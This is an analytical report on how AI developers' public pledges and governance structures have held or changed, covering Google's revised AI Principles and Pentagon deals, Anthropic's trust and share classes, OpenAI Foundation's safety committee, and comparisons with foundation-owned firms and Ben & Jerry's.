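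Critics had been pressing the company for weeks, and more than 100 people had protested outside its offices on the day of its stock market debut. Whatever the motive, the delay is good evidence that Anthropic can slow down on its own when it wants to. It also weakens the claim that competition makes every unilateral pause futile, although six weeks is far shorter than the open-ended halt that the old pledge could have required. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors did not seem to think the delay would cost much.

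However, no published rule required the delay, and no rule determines when it ends. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes a new promise of sorts. He believes AI can be built safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The pledge makes no exception for what rivals do, but it applies only if the people it restrains change their minds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts this optimism without arguing for it.

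### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic has held to a different kind of limit despite the consequences. It asked the US government for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier it considers a danger to security. That designation can lead a company to lose government work and make other contractors wary of it.

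Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the two designations rested on different laws, and that the appeals judges accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

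Anthropic could have used its argument about rivals here too, since another company could supply the military if Anthropic refused. It kept its limits anyway, so competition does not always decide what the company does. But the limits were easier to keep than the pause. They named two specific uses, so Anthropic could not easily have reinterpreted them, and giving way would have been hard to hide from its staff. Refusing one customer, even a very powerful one, also leaves Anthropic free to keep building stronger models. A long pause would risk its place among the leading developers, a position Amodei believes gives it more power to raise industry standards.

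## What became of the pledges of Google and other AI developers?

Google also had a published limit on military work, but removed it in February 2025. Fourteen months later, it agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Google is a useful comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic because it is an ordinary for-profit company, with neither a controlling nonprofit nor public benefit status.

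### From a motto to a list of exclusions

When Google went public in 2004, its prospectus featured the motto "Don't be evil". The motto was not legally binding, as Ortutay (2026) notes in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, and it was too vague to test. In spring 2018 Google quietly cut it from the opening of its staff code of conduct but left it in the last line.

Google made a much more specific promise that June, after staff protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. Google published seven AI Principles and a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons. It called the principles "concrete standards" that would affect its business decisions, and linked them to the letter its founders had written for the 2004 share sale.

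Kelleher (2018) was less impressed, in an article headlined *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. "Vague" was a fair description of the surveillance clause, which ruled out only surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms", which no agreed list defines. The weapons clause was clearer. Google never promised to avoid all military work, and said it would continue work on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue.

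### What the 2025 revision changed

Google replaced the seven principles with three in February 2025. The main differences between the 2018 text and the new version, Google's *AI Principles*, are these:

| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not build technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people | No equivalent |
| Surveillance | Google will not build technologies for surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms" | No equivalent |
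| International law and human rights | Google will not build technologies whose purpose contravenes them | Google will use oversight, due diligence and feedback to "align with" them |
| Other harm | Google will go ahead only if benefits substantially outweigh risks, and will add safety constraints | Google will go ahead where benefits substantially outweigh foreseeable risks |
| Human control | "Appropriate human direction and control", with opportunities for explanation and appeal | "Appropriate human oversight", with no mention of explanation or appeal |
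| Privacy | Opportunity for notice and consent | "Promoting privacy and security" |

Google kept almost unchanged the part of its old list that called for weighing benefits against risks, but it removed the clauses that ruled out certain uses regardless of their benefits.

Suppose an army asks Google for software that picks out enemy soldiers for a drone to shoot, which can be lawful in wartime. Google would have had to refuse under the 2018 text, because the software's purpose is to injure people. The 2025 text allows Google to weigh the deaths against the defence of a country and accept the work if it thinks the benefits are large enough.

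### Google's reasons

Google explained the update in *Responsible AI*, a blog post of 4 February 2025 by James Manyika, a senior executive, and Demis Hassabis, who then ran its laboratory Google DeepMind. They argued that billions of people now used AI, that governments and standards bodies had published shared frameworks for it, and that democracies should lead in a global competition. They concluded that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

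The last of these is a serious argument for dropping the weapons clause. A democracy may need AI to defend itself, and its armed forces may have to use something worse if Google refuses to help. But this argument doesn't explain why Google also dropped the clause on surveillance, since a government that respects human rights should have little need for surveillance that violates international norms. The shared frameworks are a weak substitute for these clauses. Google says it uses the framework from NIST, the US standards agency, for its own reporting, but that framework is a voluntary method for managing risk and prohibits nothing.

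In their post, Manyika and Hassabis did not mention that Google had removed anything, an omission Bicheno (2025) pointed out in *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles… well, it has others*. When the news agency AFP asked about the dropped promises, a spokesperson referred it to the same post, according to Fortune (2025). Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, relied on screenshots to show the earlier wording.

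In 2018 Google reserved the right to adapt its approach as it learned, but it never explained what it had learned about weapons or surveillance that made the old clauses wrong. It had written those clauses because of a Pentagon contract, so they were meant to withstand military demand. Google's managers made the change themselves, opened up a large market by doing so, and put nothing equally strong in the clauses' place. This was drift, and Google gave worse notice of it than Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

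Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned from DeepMind over its military work, reports in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Hassabis insisted in 2026 that the principles "haven't changed". Their text has changed, though his claim could be true of the weighing of benefits and risks.

### Google's military work since the revision

Some of Google's military work predates the revision. In 2021, while the 2018 principles were in force, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing agreement with the Israeli government worth roughly $1.2 billion. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, describes it as supplying AI tools to Israel's military and to leading weapons manufacturers. The principles had therefore not kept Google as far from weapons as many employees believed.

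The work grew quickly after the revision. In July 2025 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. More than 400 pages of paperwork show that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting" (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). In December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for its staff that ran on Google's Gemini models. It had 80,000 users at launch and 1.5 million daily users by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). Rival models joined it only on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

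Google signed the classified deal on 27 April 2026 (Bloomberg, *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026), as an amendment to its existing contract. Under its terms, Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts quoted in Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) think this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI adds that Google must remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. He thought OpenAI's contract gave a firmer guarantee on surveillance, though only part of that contract was public and other clauses might weaken the guarantee.

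Google defends its agreement with the Pentagon partly by pointing to other companies that do similar work. A statement in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) describes Google as proud to belong to a "broad consortium" that supports national security. On 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The government had also just designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which showed that a company could be penalised for refusing.

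The 2018 text may not have prevented this deal. Injuring people is not the principal purpose of a general model like Gemini, so a lawyer could have argued that the weapons clause did not apply. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that such models are still too large and slow to run on something like a drone, and was more worried about the precedent for later systems.

The old clause would have mattered more for custom work, where Google has shown some restraint without it. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that in February 2026, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. So Google can still refuse work after weighing its benefits and risks. But the 2018 text would probably have kept it from entering the contest at all, and no published rule stops it from entering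 another such contest.

In October 2026 Google told the BBC that it follows a consistent process for reviewing and signing government contracts, which includes complying with its AI Principles. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's report, also gives the view of Andreas Kirsch, who had just resigned from DeepMind, that Google cannot veto how the Pentagon uses its AI and knows little about how it is deployed. If he is right, Google can assess a contract before signing it but cannot assess most of the later uses, which makes even the weaker 2025 principles hard to apply.

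### DeepMind's search for independence

DeepMind's founders had foreseen some of this. Google bought the London laboratory for $600 million in January 2014, after Hassabis, one of the founders, had spent much of the previous year negotiating the terms. According to *DeepMind and Google*, the laboratory would operate separately from Google, and an agreement gave an ethics board control over any artificial general intelligence the laboratory created. TIME reported in 2024 that Google also promised the founders never to use their technology for military or surveillance purposes. Google did not name the ethics board's members, so outsiders could not tell whether the board did anything.

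DeepMind's founders spent years seeking more independence from Google. They proposed a partial spin-off and the kind of legal structure nonprofits use, because they thought a single company should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks in late April 2021. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, notes that Google had been covering the laboratory's large losses. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, adds that a board staffed mostly with Google executives would now review DeepMind's work.

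Either side of a contract can normally go to court to enforce it, but this protection stops working when one side buys the other. After the sale, Google owned DeepMind, chose its directors and set its budget, so DeepMind could hardly sue Google without Google's permission. Nobody outside the company had a right to enforce the agreement. The founders might have sued as individuals if they were parties to it, but they would have been suing their employer over terms the public had never seen.

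Putting the promise in DeepMind's articles would have made any change to it more formal and visible. That would not have been enough, because a company's sole owner can usually amend its articles. The founders needed an independent body whose consent Google had to obtain, and they needed to demand one before the sale, when they could still refuse to sell. By 2021 their main leverage was the threat to leave.

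DeepMind has since moved closer to its parent. On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs daily operations from California and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. According to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), engineers said the laboratory was losing some of its independence. Google disputes this and says DeepMind will keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

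### xAI and Meta

Elon Musk's xAI began in March 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's public benefit corporation. Nevada law requires such a company to pursue "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that xAI had given up this status by May 2024, a change the company had not announced. At about the same time, Musk was suing OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its founding purpose.

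The practical loss was probably small, since the wording was very broad and the public could not have enforced it. But the case shows that a special legal form does not stop owners from dropping a purpose unless someone else has to agree.

Meta committed to open release, which lets anyone download a model's weights. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future". A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", and in April 2026 the company released its Muse Spark model without the weights.

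Meta was open about this, and Zuckerberg had never promised to release everything. He said in a 2024 interview that Meta would hold back a model if releasing it seemed irresponsible, so the change would be an honest revision if the reason was safety. If Meta mainly wanted to stop giving rivals its best work, the change is harder to reconcile with the 2024 essay, in which Zuckerberg dismissed the worry about losing a technical advantage.

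### Did the legal form make a difference?

These companies moved in similar directions under quite different legal forms:

| Company | Legal form at the time of the promise | Promise | Time until the change | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Ordinary company | No AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms | 6 years 8 months | New text announced, removal not mentioned |
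| OpenAI | Company controlled by a nonprofit | Cap on investors' returns | 6 years 7 months | Announced months ahead |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation with a trust | Pause without adequate safeguards | 2 years 5 months | Announced on the day |
| Meta | Ordinary company | Open release | About 1 year | Announced |
| xAI | Benefit corporation | The legal status itself | About 14 months | None |

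Google, an ordinary company, kept its pledge on paper the longest. OpenAI gave the most notice of its changes, probably because two attorneys general could object to its restructuring. xAI gave the least notice. It also had a special legal form, as a benefit corporation, but nobody outside the company seems to have had a similar power to object.

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three ultimately resolve tensions "in favor of financial interest". The companies have broadly moved in that direction, but the conclusion is too strong as a general rule. Anthropic kept its limits on military use at considerable risk to its business, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

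Five companies are too few to show whether legal form caused any of this. They faced the same competition and rising costs over the same few years, so they might have changed course together whatever their structure. Some promises were also harder to keep than others. A cap on returns costs nothing until profits are enormous, whereas a pledge to pause can become expensive with the next model, so how long a promise lasted is weak evidence of how committed the company was. Finally, founders choose their company's legal form, and those who care most about a mission may be more likely to set up a trust, and more likely to refuse a contract even without a trust.

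Military work offers the most obvious comparison, because several companies faced much the same demand within months of each other. Anthropic refused, while Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all ordinary companies, accepted. OpenAI also accepted, although by then it was a public benefit corporation like Anthropic. Anthropic's trust or the views of its managers might explain the difference.

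## Which legal and ownership structures keep a mission binding?

xAI's owners could drop its special legal status because nobody else seems to have had to agree. DeepMind's agreement with Google lost most of its force once Google owned DeepMind. A mission lock is an arrangement that tries to prevent both problems by giving someone other than the owners and managers a say over the purpose. How well it works depends mostly on who can change the purpose, who can remove the directors, who gains financially and who can sue. A lock can be strong on one of these and still fail on another, since someone who can replace the directors may never need to touch the purpose.

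### What Delaware's public benefit law requires

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's operating company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public, states the company's public benefit as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

Delaware law lets directors give up profit for this benefit but rarely requires them to. It doesn't rank the benefit above or below the other interests they have to balance. Directors meet their duty to balance these interests if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and reach a decision that some person of sound judgement could approve. A board that read a careful memo on a risky model would probably meet this duty whether it released the model or held it back.

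That permission can still matter in a takeover. Ortutay quotes Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Gadinis argues that the offer was so high that the directors' duty to shareholders obliged them to sell, even if they had distrusted Musk. A public benefit corporation's directors could also have weighed the effect on public debate.

To sue over the balancing duty, shareholders must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth, whichever is less. Before Anthropic's offering, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, put the company's expected value at $1.5 trillion. Two per cent of that is $30 billion, which very few investors could put together. Once Anthropic listed in November, shareholders with $2 million of stock, about one part in 750,000 of the company,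 could sue. Listing therefore made the duty much easier to enforce, though a shareholder who wins a suit for more caution may well lose money on the shares. People who are harmed by the company but own no stock have no such claim.

A Delaware public benefit corporation can give up that status fairly easily. When the state created the form in 2013, a company needed the votes of two thirds of its shares to leave it. Legislators removed that rule in 2020, so the board can now propose the change and a simple majority of the voting shares can approve it, unless the company's certificate of incorporation requires more. A public benefit corporation must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but no outsider has to check the report.

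On its own, the legal form changes what directors may consider but leaves the same people in charge. Founders who want to keep the mission binding have to combine it with another mechanism.

### Companies owned by foundations

In northern Europe, founders have long kept a company's mission binding by giving its controlling shares to a foundation. The foundation has no owners, so nobody can buy it and the founder can't take the shares back.

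The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk through a holding company, with about 28% of the capital but roughly 77% of the votes. The foundation's purposes are to give its companies a stable basis and to support science and humanitarian work. A Danish public authority must approve any change to these purposes. The Carl Zeiss Foundation, which the physicist Ernst Abbe set up in Germany in 1889, owns all of the optics company Carl Zeiss and the glassmaker Schott and may not sell them. Abbe's 1896 statute also set rules on working hours and limited managers' pay relative to workers'. Later generations revised the statute heavily, and in 2004 the foundation turned the two businesses into stock corporations but kept all the shares.

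The best evidence on foundation-owned companies comes from Denmark. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that these companies changed owners and managers less often than others, borrowed less and survived longer. In 2004, Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that listed Danish companies with foundation owners performed at least as well financially as other listed Danish companies. Many economists would have expected them to do worse, because no one at the top of such a company gets rich by monitoring it closely.

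Selection probably explains some of this. Founders tend to give away companies that are already doing well, and a cautious founder may choose both a foundation and low debt. Survival also doesn't show loyalty to a purpose, since a foundation can protect a company for a century while the company pursues whatever sells.

In October 2025 Novo Nordisk's chairman and six other directors announced that they would leave after a dispute with the Novo Nordisk Foundation over how much of the board to replace. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had once run the company, took over as chairman. The foundation had real power and used it quickly, but mainly because the company was losing ground to a rival in weight-loss drugs. A foundation whose purpose includes the company's commercial health has little reason to restrain the company.

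The model also suits companies that fund their growth from their own profits. AI developers need far more money than a Danish brewer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. In the United States, tax law has since 1969 stopped most private foundations from holding more than about a fifth of a business.

### Ben & Jerry's and the limits of a contract

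The ice cream company Ben & Jerry's tried to keep its social mission binding when it sold the whole business to Unilever in 2000 for $326 million. The merger agreement created an independent board with primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and gave Unilever primary responsibility for finance and operations. The independent directors chose their own successors and could sue to enforce the agreement.

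This was much stronger than DeepMind's arrangement because the terms were known and a body that Unilever did not appoint could go to court over them.

Ben & Jerry's and Unilever came into conflict because a decision about where to sell ice cream is both social and operational. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in the occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever responded in June 2022 by selling the Israeli business to its local licensee, who kept selling the ice cream there. The independent board sued, a judge refused to block the sale while the case continued, and the two sides settled that December. In November 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of suppressing its statements on Gaza, and later alleged that Unilever had removed the brand's chief executive over the brand's activism.

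Unilever spun off its ice cream business in December 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which inherited the agreement and the dispute. Magnum soon introduced a nine-year limit on directors' service, which made the independent board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, ineligible to continue. Term limits are common good practice, but this one also removed the person who had fought the owner hardest. An owner who can set the conditions for serving on an independent board has a good deal of influence over it.

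The contract held for about two decades without a public dispute, and when one came, it let the board be heard in court. But the board had no say over the budget, could not stop the sale of a subsidiary, and had to spend years in court contesting decisions that Unilever carried out in days.

### How Anthropic divides its votes

Anthropic's structure puts the guardian inside the company's certificate, with a right to choose directors. The registration statement describes five classes of stock, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, fills in the details:

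| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mostly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company that the seven founders own | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | None |
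| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Most seats on the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | None |

The trust has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in the company. In October, one seat was empty. The four trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist.

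The founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote however many shares Anthropic sells, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined. If a majority of the founders can't agree, the share votes in line with the Class A shares, so the other shareholders decide. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

Unlike the trustees, the founders stand to gain a lot. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. That makes each founder's stake roughly 1.4%, worth about $21 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation. Each has pledged to give away 80%, which would leave about $4 billion. Someone with $4 billion at stake plainly still cares more about the share price than a trustee with nothing at stake, though how much they care is hard to say.

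The trust's power depends on the seventh seat on the board. According to Ortutay, the trust elects three directors by itself, and the other shareholders, in practice the founders, elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but it cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, says the trust can appoint and remove four directors, including the seventh. The registration statement fits either account, since it says the trust "generally" has this authority over a majority of the board. If the committee's consent is required, the trust cannot secure a majority on its own.

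That looks like a step back. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous analysis of the certificate in force before the offering, loops (2026) found that the trust elected four of the seven directors and found nothing in the certificate that let other shareholders override it. An unpublished voting agreement may already have limited the trust's choice. If it did not, the trust lost sole control of the deciding seat just as Anthropic began selling shares to the public.

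The nominating committee limits the trust's power over the board, but that power is also the legal reason a founder can sit on the committee. Nasdaq normally expects a listed company to have an independent nominating committee, but exempts a "controlled company". KSL explains that Anthropic counts as one because the trust controls most board seats, and that the company used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a founder, on the committee.

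### If the trustees want to stop a release

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model in three weeks, and the trustees conclude that it is too dangerous. They can't simply forbid the release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the registration statement expressly denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. They can advise the company and, under its safety policy, ask for an outside review.

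To force a delay they need the board. Suppose the three directors the trust elects alone agree with it, and the three that the founders elect do not:

| The seventh director | For a delay | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the trustees | 4 | 3 | The board can order a delay |
| Agrees with the founders | 3 | 4 | The release goes ahead |
| Does not exist, because the seat is empty | 3 | 3 | The chief executive breaks the tie |

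The last row matters because a seat the trust fails to fill can give the deciding vote to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom the trust is supposed to check. loops notes that one of the trust's four seats had been empty since May 2026, and that Amodei broke ties under the certificate then in force. The offering may have changed that rule.

The trustees can replace their own three directors if those directors disagree with them, but this takes time and still leaves the trustees one vote short. Gadinis told Ortutay that trustees who disagree with the directors "may not be able to remove a majority". The question may not even reach the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit rule requiring management to refer such a release to the directors.

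A trust that works by choosing directors therefore has to choose them well long before an emergency. Anthropic's board has a committee on safety and risk, and in October its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both hold trust seats, according to loops, who inferred it in Liddell's case. Both know how large institutions manage risk, but it is less clear whether they could judge a disputed argument about a model's hidden goals against the advice of the people who built it.

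The Delaware suit wouldn't help the trustees much either. As the statute is written, the trust would not qualify to sue over the balancing duty, because its one share, which pays nothing, is neither 2% of the company nor worth $2 million. It would have to rely on its own agreements or on a sympathetic shareholder.

### If the founders want to overrule the trustees

On most questions the founders don't have to overrule anyone, because one is chief executive, another is president, and together they decide any ordinary shareholder vote. Conflict would arise only if a majority of the board turned against them or if they wanted to change the trust.

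If a trust-backed majority tried to remove Dario Amodei as chief executive, the founders could re-elect their own three directors but couldn't dismiss the trust's. They could use the nominating committee to refuse an unwelcome seventh director, but to remove a hostile one already in place, they would need the trust to agree also.

The remaining route is to weaken the trust. Before the offering, converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several kinds of shareholder. But when Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It presented this as a failsafe, because the arrangement was an experiment and the trustees might be wrong.

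After the offering, employees seem to have taken over part of that role. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that employees vote through their Class E shares, which they lose if they go to work for a competitor.

This is better than letting the founders act alone, because they would have to persuade thousands of people, most of whom joined a company that advertised its caution. But those people also work for the founders, and many own stock. If Anthropic's staff sided with their chief executive, as OpenAI's did in 2023, the trust would lose in the kind of crisis it was created to handle.

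The same provision would look more reasonable if the trustees were at fault, for example if someone captured the trust and used it for political ends. KSL reports that even if the Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. Any lock strong enough to resist bad founders will also protect bad trustees, so a way to override it is not in itself a design error, though it matters who has to agree to the override.

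Outsiders could not examine much of this until recently. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as able to block important decisions under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements with its registration statement because it wanted to sell shares. This was three years after it first cited the trust as a reason for confidence.

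Anthropic's trust should gain influence over time, because its share never expires and the founders' share lapses when most of them have gone. The board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer would need at least two elections to win control. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company at that point, but thinks it resembles a good governance body more than one focused on AI safety.

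### What the OpenAI Foundation can do

OpenAI's nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has a more direct power through its Safety and Security Committee, which can require the company to take precautions, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when a model passes the company's own risk thresholds. California's attorney general made preserving the committee a condition of not opposing the 2025 restructuring, in a memorandum signed with OpenAI.

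Not For Private Gain reports that only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, that it can also dismiss them, and that other parties can't weaken its oversight powers without its approval. OpenAI must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before any change to the company's mission or any transaction that would narrow the Foundation's rights. The attorneys general can hire experts at OpenAI's expense to examine such a plan, and they meet senior executives every quarter.

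Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote. The Foundation holds 26% of the shares, so if it votes against a removal and each share carries one vote, about 90% of the remaining 74% would have to agree. Shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in a year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements. This power is weak, but the prospect of losing a lucrative and prestigious seat may still discourage directors from opposing them.

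OpenAI's committee starts with much more power than Anthropic's trustees to stop a dangerous release. Under the company's safety framework, an internal group assesses the model and the chief executive or a deputy decides whether to release it. The committee can then order a halt without a vote of the company's board and without replacing anyone. The memorandum also treats all the committee's decisions as safety and security matters, on which the company's directors may consider only the mission. The directors therefore may not give weight to an investor's objection that the halt is too expensive.

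Shareholders can't dismiss the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, either. He sits only on the Foundation's board, as the memorandum requires of any chair.

The weakness is that most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company it is supposed to watch. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical audit of the memorandum's first year, finds that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors are also directors of the company. If the Foundation had to decide whether to dismiss the company's directors for neglecting the mission, those nine would be voting on their own dismissal. They must also switch between two duties, often over the same facts. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with such an overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

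Some directors' own investments complicate matters further. According to the audit, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, while Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, personally held equity in Cerebras. This doesn't show that the contract was a bad one, but it means that directors could gain personally from OpenAI's decisions, in addition to the Foundation with its 26% stake.

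The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who served only the Foundation. On 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, it chose Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher who once ran alignment work at OpenAI. Christiano also attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The audit treats the appointment as the bare minimum, made amid the uproar over the Hugging Face breach, and that is fair if the appointment is judged only by the number of directors.

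Christiano's role may still matter more than his one vote in 11 suggests. The directors who tried to remove Altman in 2023 complained that they could not rely on what he told them. Christiano understands the technology, hears the company's directors discuss it and owes nothing to shareholders, so he is well placed to notice a misleading account. He can report it to the Foundation's board, where he does have a vote, but he would need the support of at least five other directors to win a vote there.

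The committee also needs staff. Not For Private Gain says the committee must be well resourced to be effective, and that part of its remit is either undefined or set out in documents OpenAI has not published. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, but its head of safety gave the public explanation, and there seems to be no public record of the committee ordering a halt.

### Does structure yield to the market?

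Lévesque thinks that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all end up favouring financial interests, whatever their certificates of incorporation contain, because AI development costs so much that each has to keep raising money.

No share class protects a company from pressure that an investor applies through a contract rather than through the board. Rijo reports, for example, that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Google's Class N shares normally carry no votes, but the funding terms still give it influence. If Anthropic held back a profitable model and missed a target, it could lose access to the money. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contract, so outsiders can't work out how long a delay would put the funding at risk.

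The pressure is weaker than it sounds, at least for now. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion in hand in October and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. Investors don't seem to insist on control either. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with such a structure have outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. People bought Anthropic's shares even though the company disclosed in its registration statement that they would generally be unable to affect any vote.

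OpenAI's restructuring is the harder objection to Lévesque. Because OpenAI was a nonprofit, two attorneys general could object to its original plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit instead kept the right to appoint directors and gained a defined power to stop a release. Its stake was also larger than the 9% to 19% that reports in January 2025 had suggested. Investors still got much of what they wanted, including the end of the profit cap. But OpenAI's legal form changed the terms of the restructuring, which an ordinary company would not have had to negotiate with anyone outside it.

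Anthropic's costly decisions are weaker evidence against her argument than they first appear. Its refusal of the Pentagon's terms and its six-week training delay show that a company can put something ahead of revenue. But Amodei publicly took responsibility for both, and there is no evidence that the trust required either. The structure protected Amodei from shareholders who might have objected. In its registration statement, as quoted by KSL, Anthropic defends this by saying the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true of these seven people in 2026, but on that reasoning the Class F share locks in the founders' judgement, which protects the mission only while the two agree.

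Frazier makes a similar point about the trustees, calling their selection "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in the interview with Stokel-Walker. The founders helped choose the first trustees, which could make the trust more faithful to the mission or less independent of the people it oversees. Gadinis emphasises disclosure more, and thinks questions from investors and the public may discipline Anthropic as much as anything in its certificate. Anthropic has already disclosed the trust agreement because of the offering, after outsiders had requested it for years without success.

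An unused power can still have an effect, because managers who expect a veto may not propose what would provoke it. This makes the trust and the Foundation's committee difficult to judge from outside, since a year without a veto could mean either that managers respect the guardian or that the guardian is passive. Lévesque's generalisation would be in doubt if either body blocked a profitable plan that the chief executive wanted, and the decision held. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has shown that a controlling foundation can win a fight with a board. Among AI companies, the closest thing to such a test is still the attempt by OpenAI's directors to dismiss Altman in 2023. They had full legal authority to do so but lost within five days.

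## Can employees hold an organisation to its values?

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees forced the board to reinstate a chief executive it had the legal right to dismiss. So the staff of an AI company can have more power than its board. But they used that power to restore a leader, and it is less clear that employees can make managers keep a promise the managers want to drop.

### Leaving and speaking up

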